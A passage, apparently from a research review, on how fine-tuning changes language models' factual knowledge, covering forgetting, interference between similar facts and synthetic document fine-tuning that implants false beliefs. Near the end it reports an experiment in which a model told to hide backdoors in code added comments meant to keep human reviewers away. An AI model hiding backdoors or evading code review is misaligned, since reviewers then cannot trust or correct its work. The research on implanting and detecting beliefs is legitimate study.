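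Performance peaked at 240 examples whatever the grade, and training on more could lower it even when the facts were well known. This seems at odds with Kaplan and colleagues' stable results on known facts. However, the two groups used different scores, and an average over all grades includes weakly known facts, which also suffered when Kaplan and colleagues trained only on known facts. Novelty therefore probably accounts for much, but not all, of the damage from fine-tuning.

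### Low-rank adapters

All these experiments except a few of Kaplan and colleagues' changed the model's own weights directly. Many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead, because it is cheaper. It freezes each chosen weight matrix W₀ and trains a small correction:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small, so training adjusts only r(d + k) numbers instead of d × k. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and a rank of 16, that is about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

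Training a small adapter instead of all the model's weights protects old facts only slightly better. In Kaplan and colleagues' setting, adapters of rank 16 and 64 learned about 95% of the unknown facts and left accuracy on the held-out facts at 81% and 83%, compared with 78% for full fine-tuning. Removing the adapter restores the old knowledge, because the original weights are unchanged, but it also removes the new facts.

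In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) used rank-1 adapters to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct between 1 and 3,000 facts it did not know. The model learned sets of up to 500 facts almost perfectly, and it learned 98% of the facts in the set of 3,000. They then asked each version of the model more than 21,000 questions, including 2,732 that the original model had always answered correctly.

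After learning one new fact, the model could no longer answer five of those 2,732 questions in any of ten attempts. After learning ten facts, it could no longer answer 409 of the questions, or 15%. After learning a hundred, it could no longer answer 314, so the damage did not simply grow with the number of new facts.

The ten-fact model also gave less than half as many different answers as the original. In models trained on so few facts, one answer, the French town of Alençon, came up 9,393 times. Ten facts fit into one training batch, so this model received only ten updates, all from the same examples, at a learning rate 100 times the one used for PaLM 2-S. Adapters often need higher rates than full fine-tuning, but some of this damage probably comes from the training settings rather than the new facts.

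The model also declined fewer questions after fine-tuning. The original model declined 3,189 questions, about 15% of the total. After being taught one new fact it declined 758, and after ten it declined none. This helped with a few questions, which the model now answered correctly, but it guessed on nearly all the others it had previously declined. A test that counts only correct answers would not detect this guessing.

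### Ordinary instruction data

Most developers fine-tune on instructions with long answers, which bring in facts along the way, rather than on thousands of bare questions about record labels and birthplaces. Kaplan and colleagues tried this with 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses. The Qwen model's accuracy on known facts rose from 82% to 87% over three epochs, then fell to just under 80% by the fifth. It ended less than 3 points below where it had started, a difference of about six answers on the 229-question test.

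Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, controlled the facts in such answers. They split responses written by volunteers into separate claims and tested whether Qwen 3 4B knew each one by asking five questions about it and collecting two answers to each question. A claim counted as known if the model gave a supporting answer to at least two of the questions and a contradicting answer to no more than two. By this standard, the model already knew 79% of the factual claims.

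They then made three training sets with the same prompts, in which all, half or none of the factual claims were known, and asked each resulting model for short biographies of 500 people. Wikipedia supported 52% of the claims made by the model trained only on known claims, and 39 to 40% of those made by the other two. Going from half known to none known made almost no difference, so the effect was not linear, unlike in PaLM 2-S.

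Unlike the errors in the question-and-answer experiments, a false claim in a biography may concern something the model never knew, so the result shows more invention but not necessarily any loss of knowledge. Caution accounts for part of the improvement. The model trained only on known claims declined to write 214 of the 500 biographies, while the half-known and all-unknown versions declined 13 and 4. It also produced fewer supported claims (2,679) than the half-known version (4,268).

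All three training sets contained the same 302 refusal examples, so the difference in caution must have come from the other answers. Those answers differed in length as well as familiarity, averaging 16.5 claims in the all-known set and 12.6 in the all-unknown set, and Becker and colleagues did not control for this. But longer answers seem unlikely to teach a model to refuse more often. Training a model to state things it doesn't know probably teaches it to answer whether it knows or not.

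## Why known facts are lost

There are three possible explanations for why fine-tuning makes models fail questions they used to answer correctly. The model may learn to answer whether or not it knows the answer, as Becker and colleagues' model seemed to. It may lack the capacity to store more facts, so that new facts replace old ones. Or the new facts may disturb the stored facts that most resemble them. Kaplan and colleagues designed an experiment in which these explanations predict different results.

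### The habit of answering

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that fine-tuning on example answers can teach a model to guess. If an example contains a fact the model hasn't learned, the model can't learn to retrieve it, so it learns to produce an answer that sounds right. The Decoder reports that he distinguished wrong guesses from "pattern completion", in which a model fails to express its uncertainty, accepts a doubtful premise or continues an earlier mistake. Goldberg's *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023) repeats Schulman's argument as a reason not to rely on example answers alone.

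In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) predicted that a model fine-tuned on questions it can't answer would learn to guess blindly, because this still lowers its training loss. A blind guess gives each answer the probability it has among the unfamiliar training examples. To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice exam questions, having first measured how well the model could answer each one. In one run, the correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions were half B and half C. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's predictions moved towards the same split, whatever the correct answer was. In another run, the unfamiliar answers were spread evenly across all four letters, and the predictions moved towards an even spread.

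The blind guess can also be "I don't know". When Kang and colleagues replaced the training answers to unfamiliar trivia questions with that reply, the model increasingly gave it to unfamiliar test questions and still got most familiar ones right. When they assigned the same number of these replies to training questions at random, the model declined to answer familiar and unfamiliar questions alike.

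This is good evidence about what a model outputs when it lacks a fact. It is a much weaker explanation of why a model loses one, because Kang and colleagues' models still answered most familiar questions correctly. A guess can replace a known fact only after something has weakened the model's recall of that fact.

### A full memory

A model's weights can store only a limited amount of information. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, pretrained very small models, with 6 million parameters, on English and Spanish text, one on 20 tokens per parameter and another on 17,000. They then fine-tuned both on Spanish, penalizing changes to each model's earlier predictions. The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained one had no spare capacity, so it could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English.

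This could matter in practice, since developers train some small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter so that they take little compute to run. Capacity sets a minimum amount of forgetting, but ordinary fine-tuning can cause far more. With only a weak penalty, even the models with plenty of room forgot a lot of English.

A rough calculation also suggests that capacity isn't the main problem when the new facts are short. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 1.5 billion parameters holds about 3 billion bits. Identifying one of 200 countries takes just under 8 bits, so recording which country each of a million towns is in would take less than 0.3% of that capacity. A real network stores facts less efficiently, but the estimate would have to be wrong by a large factor before a million such facts could displace much of what the model has already stored.

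### The invented towns

Kaplan and colleagues taught the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model the countries of between 1,000 and 1,000,000 invented towns, which had either name-like names such as Bergadena or random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The answers were real countries chosen at random. The three explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Name-like towns | Random identifiers |
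|---|---|---|
| Habit of answering | Known facts lost | About the same loss |
| Full memory | Loss grows with the number of towns | Loss grows in the same way |
| Interference between similar facts | Loss grows with the number of towns | Little loss at any number |

The model learned all the new facts in both conditions. When the towns had name-like labels, accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell by several points even with 1,000 towns, and by 39 points with a million. When they had random identifiers, accuracy never fell by more than 4 points.

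To test whether the amount of similarity mattered, they made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of a name-like town with pieces of identifiers. They then taught the model 10,000 facts using each kind of name. The table gives each kind's cosine similarity to real cities before this training and the loss of known facts that followed.

| Names of the new towns | Similarity to real cities | Loss on known facts (points) |
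|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The type of answer made almost no difference. With a million name-like towns, the loss was 38 points when the answers were real countries, 38 when they were invented countries and 41 when they were random labels. With identifiers it was 4 points in all three cases.

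These results count strongly against a general habit of guessing, because the model practised answering questions about unknown places equally in both conditions. They don't exclude a narrower habit. All the random identifiers begin with "Loc_", so the model could learn to guess only about places with that prefix. The name-like towns have no such marker, so the model might learn to guess about anything that looks like a town.

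The model's internal representations suggest that more than guessing is involved. Kaplan and colleagues measured how far the representations of known places shifted in a middle layer, using 1 minus the cosine similarity to their original positions. In both conditions, the shift reached about 0.05 during the first epoch, as the model learned the question format. It then stayed at that level with identifiers but grew to about 0.11 with name-like towns, where the places also moved relative to one another rather than only shifting as a group.

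### A memory in which facts overlap

To explain why overlap matters, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model's factual memory as a single matrix W. Each stored subject x has a key k_x, which is the model's representation of it, and each answer y has a vector u_y. The memory is the sum of all the stored pairs:

W = Σ u_answer(x) k_xᵀ

To answer a question about x, the model gives every possible answer y the score u_y · (W k_x) and picks the highest. If all the keys had length 1 and were at right angles to one another, W k_x would return exactly the stored answer. Real keys overlap, so W k_x also returns a little of the answers stored for similar subjects.

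Suppose the model now trains on a new subject n with answer a. The loss is −log p(a), and its slope with respect to the score of an answer y is p(y), minus 1 if y is the correct answer. One training step with learning rate η therefore changes the memory by

ΔW = η (u_a − ū) k_nᵀ

where ū is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. The step raises the correct answer and lowers whatever the model would have said. For an old subject h, it changes the score of y by

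u_y · (ΔW k_h) = η [u_y · (u_a − ū)] × (k_n · k_h)

The part in square brackets depends only on the answers. The last part is the overlap between the two keys, which determines how much of the change reaches the old fact.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model scores Italy 0.5 higher than Greece as the location of Milan. Training it on "Bergadena is in Greece" raises Greece's score relative to Italy's by 0.8 for Bergadena. If the keys for Bergadena and Milan overlap by 0.7, Greece also gains 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 for Milan. That is more than Italy's lead, so the model now puts Milan in Greece. If the town is instead called Loc_fcfb46ee and the overlap is 0.1, Greece gains only 0.08 for Milan and Italy still leads by 0.42.

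Seven such identifiers, all in Greece, would add up to 0.56 and also flip the answer. But if the new towns are in many different countries, their pushes go in different directions and partly cancel. The typical size of the total then grows with the square root of the number of facts, so a hundred times as many facts push about ten times as hard. Kaplan and colleagues arrive at

P(h is forgotten) ≈ g( m / (η √(S/d)) )

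Here m is the stored answer's lead, d is the dimension of the keys, and S is the number of new facts times their average squared overlap with h. The function g falls as its argument rises, so facts with a small lead are lost first. This fits the larger losses on facts that a model only partly knows.

The formula ranks the four kinds of name correctly, but it gives the wrong amounts of damage if the measured similarities are used as the overlaps. S would be about 1,000,000 × 0.45², or 202,500, for a million identifiers, and about 5,000 for 10,000 name-like towns. The identifiers should therefore have done more damage, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the name-like towns. This is likely because much of the 0.45 comes from a component common to all names. Kaplan and colleagues balanced the countries, so pushes through this component would mostly cancel.

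They call their account qualitative, and some of its assumptions don't hold in their own experiment. The derivation keeps the keys fixed, although the representations moved. It also requires every new fact to have a different answer, which is impossible with a million towns and a couple of hundred countries. Still, the account gives developers a way to check the vague idea that similar facts interfere before training, by comparing the new subjects' representations with those of known subjects.

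### Attention to the name

A model can also answer a question wrongly because it makes too little use of the name in the question. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, give the example of a question about someone's occupation. The model can use what it has stored about the person, or it can ignore the name and say "actor", a plausible answer for almost anyone. If the training questions are about people the model barely knows, the name helps it very little, and training rewards ignoring it.

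They proved that this can happen in a transformer with one attention layer. Fine-tuning on poorly stored facts shifts attention from the name to the words that identify the type of question, while fine-tuning on well-stored facts shifts it back. When attention to the name drops below a threshold, the model stops answering with the stored fact, even if the fact is still stored unchanged. The threshold is lower for facts the model has stored more strongly. They also found that Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B were 4 to 7% more accurate after fine-tuning on the better-known half of each of three question sets than on the lesser-known half.

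This would explain why Dang and colleagues found the most damage when every training question of one type, such as those about universities, was about an unknown person. The name then never helps the model answer that type of question. A few known people in the training set are enough to make the name useful again.

Dang and colleagues measured how strongly the model attended to the name as it began its answer, averaged over the layers where this attention was strongest. Attention and accuracy both fell as the share of unknown people rose, and they fell faster when the researchers removed the known people from the affected type of question.

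To test whether the change in attention was a cause, they penalised the model during training for changing the outputs of its attention layers. With the penalty, the model lost much less accuracy on the affected attribute and on real-world questions. But on the real-world questions, attention to the name fell further with the penalty than without it, even though accuracy was better. Reduced attention to the name therefore can't be the whole explanation. The penalty applied to the attention layers' whole output, and another part of that output may have mattered more.

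Other evidence suggests that facts can be lost with little change in where the model attends. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention patterns stayed largely stable while their small model was losing old biographies. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the feed-forward layers, accuracy on known facts still ended at 78%, the same as after full fine-tuning. Attention can still shift in this setup because its inputs change, but the model can lose facts without any change to its attention weights.

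Timing may explain part of the difference. Dang and colleagues mostly trained for three epochs, but their model needed closer to 20 to learn most of the unknown facts. For much of a short run, the model can't yet answer the new questions, so the best it can do is guess based on the type of question. Kaplan and colleagues trained until the model had learned the new facts, which gives those facts time to disturb the ones already stored. Similar errors may therefore have different causes, depending on how long a developer trains the model.

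Dang and colleagues also tested how the damage spreads between tasks. They trained the model on reasoning questions about unknown people and tested it on variants of those questions about known people. Performance fell by 16.6% on variants with similar wording but a different meaning, and by 6.7% on variants with different wording but the same meaning. The larger drop with similar wording fits the idea of overlapping keys if the key includes the wording of the question as well as the name.

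### Erased or out of reach

A model that answers a question wrongly may still have the fact stored in its weights. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of this last stage, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

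Zheng and colleagues then trained the damaged model for one epoch on the questions about half of the old people and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% when they started from the model at step 150, and to 96% when they started from the model at the end of training. The retraining had supplied no facts about the people in the test, so the model must still have held them. The researchers call this spurious forgetting, and they think the loss was mostly in the model's ability to apply its knowledge to questions.

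Dang and colleagues report a similar result from training a model on unknown people and finishing with a batch of known ones that made up 20% of the data. Accuracy on the biography questions came close to that of a model trained only on known people, and was higher than when they shuffled the same data together. The final batch helped even with types of question it didn't contain, so it can't have worked just by reteaching the facts in it.

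Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found that lost facts can return without further training on old material. They split the possible answers to each question, such as the cities that could be a hometown, into two pools. They pretrained a small transformer on facts about people in group A, whose answers came from the first pool, and group B, whose answers came from the second. Then they fine-tuned it only on new people. When the new people's answers came from both pools, the model slowly and steadily lost facts about both groups. When they came only from the second pool, it kept most of the facts about group B. Its recall of group A collapsed before it had learned the new facts, partly recovered as it learned them, then slowly declined.

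Suppose the keys overlap because they all share a component. Learning a new fact then shifts the representation of every old fact through that component. These shifts largely cancel when the new answers come from both pools, but when the new answers all come from one pool, the shifts add up and move all the old representations together towards those answers. The differences between the old representations survive, so most group A facts still have the right answer ranked first within their own pool, but the answers in the other pool now outrank it.

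The recovery depends on normalisation, a standard step in transformers that rescales each representation to a fixed size. Because the size is fixed, the part that identifies each fact shrinks as the common shift grows. At first this helps with the new facts, because their individual parts still point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the right answers, the shift interferes with them, so training reduces it, which also restores the old facts. In a simplified model without normalisation, the old facts never came back. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common shift from the transformer's output scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

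That slow decline is more like real erasure. The representation of each old fact drifts towards the answers of the new facts whose keys are most similar to its own. Kaplan and colleagues describe this interference. The drift is different for each fact, so no single correction undoes it.

Palit and colleagues then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, and tracked its recall of real facts that it could state before fine-tuning. In one run, they taught it about invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities and other attributes. Recall of the old facts dropped, recovered and then declined, as in the small transformer. In another run, they taught it to name the makers of real products, which it couldn't do before, and recall of the old facts never recovered.

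In both runs, Palit and colleagues could bring back most of the lost facts by removing the strongest single direction from the change in each weight matrix. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The correction also made the model lose some of the new facts, but once training was well under way, the corrected model recalled more old facts than the uncorrected one at the same accuracy on new facts. This means the model still stored much of what seemed permanently lost in the product run but couldn't recall it. They studied only one pretrained model this way, and the two kinds of new fact differed in several respects.

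Even without fine-tuning on new facts, models store many facts they can't readily produce. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that led up to it. They counted it as known if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it in both directions. For example, it had to identify both where the band Oasis played its first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

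GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts but couldn't directly recall about a quarter to a third of them. When models trained to reason could think before answering, they recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. They recovered at most 20% of the facts they hadn't stored, so most of the gain probably came from better recall rather than lucky guesses.

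Calderon and colleagues didn't test facts that a model had lost through fine-tuning, so their recovery rates don't apply to those facts, but their method would. A researcher could give a fine-tuned model the original passage, or time to think, before counting a fact as lost. Most fine-tuning experiments test a fact with one short question, which can't distinguish a missing fact from one the model can't recall. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the losses they measured may be failures of recall.

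The user gets a wrong answer whether the fact is hidden or erased, but the repair differs. A little training on other known facts may restore access to a hidden fact. The developer has to teach an erased fact again, which requires someone to notice that it is missing.

### When similarity helps

Similar facts can interfere when their answers differ. McClelland's network learned about a trout easily because the answers about the trout were the same as for the fish it resembled. Bergadena resembles Bergamo and Milan but lies in a different country, so learning its location can interfere with what the model knows about theirs.

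Suppose instead that Bergadena, in the illustrative example, were in Italy, and that learning this raised Italy relative to Greece by 0.8. With an overlap of 0.7, Italy's lead for Milan would grow from 0.5 to 1.06, so the similarity that caused the fact about Milan to be lost when Bergadena was in Greece would now strengthen it.

Kaplan and colleagues assigned countries at random, so a new town was rarely in the same country as the real towns it most resembled. Their experiment therefore shows almost only the harmful effects of similarity. An obvious next test would teach one language model that new Italian-sounding towns are in Italy, and another that they are scattered across the world. The memory model predicts that the first would lose much less of its knowledge about real Italian towns than the second.

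Similarity helps in this way only if the old and new facts have the same answer, not just the same kind of answer. In Palit and colleagues' transformer, the answers for the people in group B came from the same pool as those for the new people. This prevented the sudden collapse for group B, but the model still gradually lost facts about them, because two people whose hometowns come from the same list of cities, for example, usually have different hometowns.

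The same limit applies to new facts that follow a pattern. In the OLMo experiment, the type of product helped the model predict its maker, much as a schema would, and the model learned these facts faster than the random ones about invented people. But this pattern kept the common shift useful, so training never removed it, and the old facts, which had different answers, stayed hidden.

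## Facts that add to what a model knows and facts that contradict it

To test the schema idea directly, researchers have to compare new facts that differ in how well they agree with what a model knows. Facts that contradict the model's knowledge agree with it least, and Clemente and colleagues tested how learning such facts affects the rest of a model's knowledge.

### Adding facts and overwriting them

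The experiments mainly used GPT-2 small, an early language model, and facts from CounterFact, a collection of about 17,000 short statements that includes false alternatives to the true answers. Training began with 2,000 facts, which represented the model's old knowledge, and continued with 1,000 new ones. After ordinary fine-tuning on the new facts, the model still got about 93% of the old ones right.

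In the other condition, they then taught the model answers that contradicted the 1,000 facts it had just learned. These answers were unrelated to the 2,000 old facts, yet the model got only 18% of the old facts right afterward. It got 24% right after a hundred contradictions and 11% after ten. Since the damage didn't grow steadily with the number of contradictions, some of it probably came from the training settings, as with the ten-fact adapter that Pletenev and colleagues trained.

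The model also needed about twice as many passes through the data to learn the contradictions, much as McClelland's network took longer to learn the penguin. Longer training could explain part of the damage in GPT-2. But when Clemente and colleagues trained low-rank adapters with the same settings for both kinds of fact, the models learned the contradictions less well than the additions and still lost most of their old knowledge. They found the same pattern in GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J.

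They also tried to protect the old facts by changing only the neurons that earlier training had used least. With additions, this kept accuracy on old facts above 98%, although learning the new ones required changing more neurons. The method didn't work with contradictions. When 20,000 of these neurons could change, the model learned nearly all of the 1,000 contradictions but kept only 8% of the old facts. With 8,000 neurons and ten contradictions, it kept 91% of the old facts but learned almost none of the contradictions.

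This is strong evidence that overwriting facts can be very destructive in small models. It is weaker evidence that contradiction itself causes the damage, because the contradictions came in a third round of training, with no third round of additions for comparison. They also overwrote facts the model had only just learned, which may have different effects from overwriting facts learned in pretraining.

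The study's invented facts were also strange. Clemente and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to rewrite real statements with imaginary names and make the results as different as possible from the originals. "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is French" became "Sylvan Myrthil's mother tongue is Sylvan", and the university in Madrid became a floating academy that travellers reach through the Cloud Realms. Additions like these contradict nothing, but they don't fit what a model knows about languages or universities, so if they are harmless, good fit can't be the reason. They may do little damage because their subjects and answers barely resemble the old ones, as Kaplan and colleagues' account of interference would predict.

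Clemente and colleagues point out that people often keep both versions of a changed fact. Someone who learns that Pluto is no longer classed as a planet still remembers that it used to be. A developer could imitate this by teaching the model that the classification changed in 2006, which adds a fact instead of replacing one. Clemente and colleagues suggest this direction but don't test it.

A developer would also need to find the contradictions before training. Clemente and colleagues built classifiers to sort incoming facts, which were right 95% of the time using a pretrained model's internal activity and 98% using only its output probabilities. Ordinary new facts may be harder to classify than ones about the Cloud Realms.

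### New facts about familiar subjects

A new fact can also fit in a weaker sense, if the model already knows its subject. In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared such facts with facts about completely new subjects. They wrote fictional biographies with five attributes (birth date, city, university, field of study and employer) and continued pretraining several small models, including GPT-2 and Phi-1.5, on them. Each person appeared between 1 and 27 times in the training text.

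They counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's ten highest-ranked tokens. By this measure, the models did better on familiar subjects than on new ones throughout training. The models also did better on people who appeared more often.

Ou and colleagues studied how the models changed by tracing circuits, the connections between a model's components that matter most for recalling a type of fact. Each circuit kept over 70% of the whole model's performance. The circuits changed quickly at first and then settled, and most of the later improvement came from better use of the same connections. Later layers first developed the ability to extract an attribute, and earlier layers then enriched the representation of the subject. The advantage of familiar subjects may come from the rich representation the model already has of them.

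It is easy to score well on this measure, because ten guesses can cover many of the likely cities or employers. Some of the advantage may also have been there from the start, since a curve can be higher throughout training without being steeper. Even if familiar subjects are easier to learn about, new facts about them aren't necessarily safe to teach, because Kaplan and colleagues found the most damage when new subjects resembled known ones. The easier learning and the damage could both occur because the new fact uses parts of the network that already store other facts.

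### Training on documents from a false world

The best evidence on plausibility comes from attempts to make models believe false claims. The standard method is synthetic document fine-tuning, which Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, a post from Anthropic. They use "belief" to mean roughly that a model behaves consistently with a claim in a wide range of situations.

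The procedure starts with a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true. In one of these worlds, bakers set the oven to 450°F for a cake instead of 350°F and use frozen butter. The researchers derive a list of key facts from the description. For each key fact, a language model then:

- lists types of document that might mention it, such as a textbook or a news article;
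- turns each type into ideas for specific documents;
- writes several documents for each idea;
- revises them to make them more realistic and consistent.

The researchers then train the target model on about 40,000 of these documents, as if they were ordinary pretraining text.

The description has to be detailed because a false claim raises further questions, such as whether a year on Earth would have a different length if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square. The universe context can answer such questions in advance so that the documents don't contradict each other.

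Wang and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Haiku with multiple-choice and open-ended questions about each claim. In the hardest test, they showed the model descriptions of the true and the false world and asked it to work out which was more likely to be real. Training shifted the model towards the false claims on the ordinary questions. On the hardest test, belief was highest for false events set after the model's training data ended, lower for earlier events and lowest for egregious falsehoods. After training on the gravity documents, for example, the model used the cubic law to solve a physics problem but recognised it as false when it saw the real law beside it.

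### Measuring depth

Slocum and colleagues built on this work by testing what they call belief depth. They implanted 24 false claims, each in a separate copy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and measured three properties.

They tested generality with tasks that depend on the claim without mentioning it. A model trained on the cake documents had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen or estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment, which depends on how long an oven lasts at its working temperature. Although all the documents were in English, the models gave answers consistent with the claims about as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English.

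To test robustness, researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text based on the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Longer reasoning made little difference. Copies of Qwen 3, each trained on one of six claims, reversed their position partway through their reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

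The third property was how the model represents the claim internally. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, to tell true statements from false ones on ordinary topics. For most of the implanted claims, the probe labelled the claim as true and the real fact as false.

A probe trained on ordinary topics might miss something that sets implanted claims apart, so they also ran a stricter test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a single 8-billion-parameter model, and included 20 other facts in the test that they had not implanted. They trained each new probe on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the one left out. These probes could use any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and true facts.

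### Plausible claims go deeper

In the main comparison, every claim had the same number of documents, produced by the same procedure. Of the studies discussed here, this one comes closest to varying plausibility while keeping the amount and form of training fixed.

| Grade | Example | What it conflicts with | Withstood challenge? | Did the strict probes detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its bid to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data | Mostly | No |
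| Earlier event | Golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf | Reports of the event | Mostly | Two claims out of five |
| Subtle falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Specialist knowledge | Mostly | Yes |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science | Less often | Yes |

The less plausible claims also took more training. Belief usually emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. By 10,000 documents, the models mostly accepted the subtle falsehoods and earlier events when asked about them directly, but belief in the egregious claims kept rising up to 40,000. So fit with existing knowledge seems to speed up learning here, but even the easier claims took thousands of documents, whereas a rat can learn a new flavour in one trial.

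Models also needed a greater variety of documents to believe implausible claims. Slocum and colleagues replaced 40,000 different documents with 2,000, repeated many times to keep the total amount of training the same. This made little difference to belief in the more plausible claims, but belief in one egregious claim, that human reviewers always ignore code below a certain kind of comment, fell from 80% to 50%.

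Learning to state a claim is different from learning to use it. In another experiment, the researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different prompts had generated them. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of the universe context. All the models did about equally well on direct questions, but those trained on more varied documents were much more likely to apply the claim in indirect tasks. Most fine-tuning studies test only recall, so they would miss this difference.

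The gravity claim shows the same gap between learning a claim and holding on to it. After training on enough documents, the models used the false law in their answers to physics problems, but they still didn't stick to it when it was compared directly with the real one. Prior knowledge therefore seems to affect both how quickly a model learns a claim and how firmly it holds it.

Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, and the larger models believed them at least as strongly as the smaller ones. Larger models might resist false claims more because they know more that contradicts them, but they probably also learn more from each document, which could outweigh any extra resistance.

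Four grades are a coarse scale, so the researchers also measured the probability the original model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. Across the 24 claims, this probability accounted for around 60% of the variation in most measures of belief after training. The model's plausibility ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, predicted belief less well.

Some of that relationship comes from the measures themselves. They record the final level of belief, so a model that already leans towards a claim needs to change less. Events after the training data ended are a clear example. Slocum and colleagues chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and made false versions in which they didn't happen. The original model often treated the false version as more likely before any further training.

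These measures also cover only the implanted claim, so they can't show whether an implausible claim damages a model's other knowledge more than a plausible one does. Clemente and colleagues asked that question about contradictions.

### What plausibility stands for

An implausible claim usually contradicts more of what a model knows. The inverse square law appears in countless textbooks and underlies what the model has read about orbits and satellites, while Dustin Johnson's move to LIV Golf was a news story. The cubic law fits general patterns less well, but it also contradicts more facts, and the model has seen those facts far more often. The experiment can't show which of these differences makes the claim hard to implant.

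Two further comparisons could separate the effects of fit and contradiction. Researchers could train one model on documents in which the people of Bergadena speak Greek, and another on documents in which they speak Finnish. This would vary fit without contradicting anything the models know. Researchers could also place Milan in Switzerland in one set of documents and in Japan in another. Both would contradict what the models know, but Switzerland is much closer to the truth.

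Document quality is another possible confound. Wang and colleagues first reported that revising the documents greatly increased belief. They later found that, because of a bug, the model writing the first drafts had not received the universe context, so some drafts were inconsistent with it. After they fixed the bug, revision helped only modestly. Slocum and colleagues also found that documents work better when they agree with the universe context and state the claim directly, while realism and reputable sources matter much less.

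A model writing about an absurd world may revert to real-world facts more often than a model writing about a golfer. The documents for egregious claims might then be less consistent, and some of the trained model's apparent resistance to those claims would come from the documents instead of its prior knowledge. Researchers could check this by rating how consistent the documents for each claim are.

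The documents also leave traces that a probe might detect. They use words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web text does, and one of the strict probes responded partly to how normal a statement seemed. So when a probe picks out an implanted claim, that doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieves it.

Slocum and colleagues labeled every document at the top as synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. This weakened belief in the egregious claims but hardly affected belief in the others. When asked, the models could easily tell from the label that the documents were false. Either they didn't use this ability during training, or it didn't stop them from absorbing the claims. A false claim that fits reasonably well with what a model already knows can get into its weights even when the claim is labeled false.

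### Repeating a claim and believing it

A model could pass many of these tests by pretending to believe a claim. For comparison, Slocum and colleagues took a model that had not been trained on the documents and told it to pretend that a claim was true. It did well on direct questions but poorly when they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. The models trained on documents did much better under that scrutiny, so they were probably not just pretending.

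When the researchers trained a model on conversations whose instructions said a claim was false but told the model to pretend it was true, the model didn't believe the claim once they removed the instructions. Putting the same instruction at the top of ordinary documents weakened the model's belief in some claims but didn't prevent it altogether. So a model's belief in a false statement depends partly on whether training presents the statement as part of a role.

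A model's behaviour can be inconsistent even when it isn't playing a role. Wang and colleagues implanted the claim about ignored comments in a model and instructed it to hide security flaws, or backdoors, in code. The model sometimes added the comments to its code, as if to keep reviewers away. Yet when shown the true and false accounts side by side, it nearly always identified the claim as false. Putting the claim in the prompt also led the model to add the comments, so adding them is weak evidence of belief.

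*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, which replicates some of Wang and colleagues' results, concludes that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies instead of crisp beliefs. This describes the gravity and comment results well. A single belief score can therefore miss cases where a model acts on a claim in one setting and rejects it in another.

Sutradhar and Roger provide some independent evidence that the effect goes beyond repetition. They trained each of several copies of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on 10,000 documents about one false fact, and again looked for words such as "false" in the models' intermediate layers. When a copy discussed its own implanted fact, these words appeared no more often than when it recalled true facts, but they still appeared for false facts it had not been trained on.

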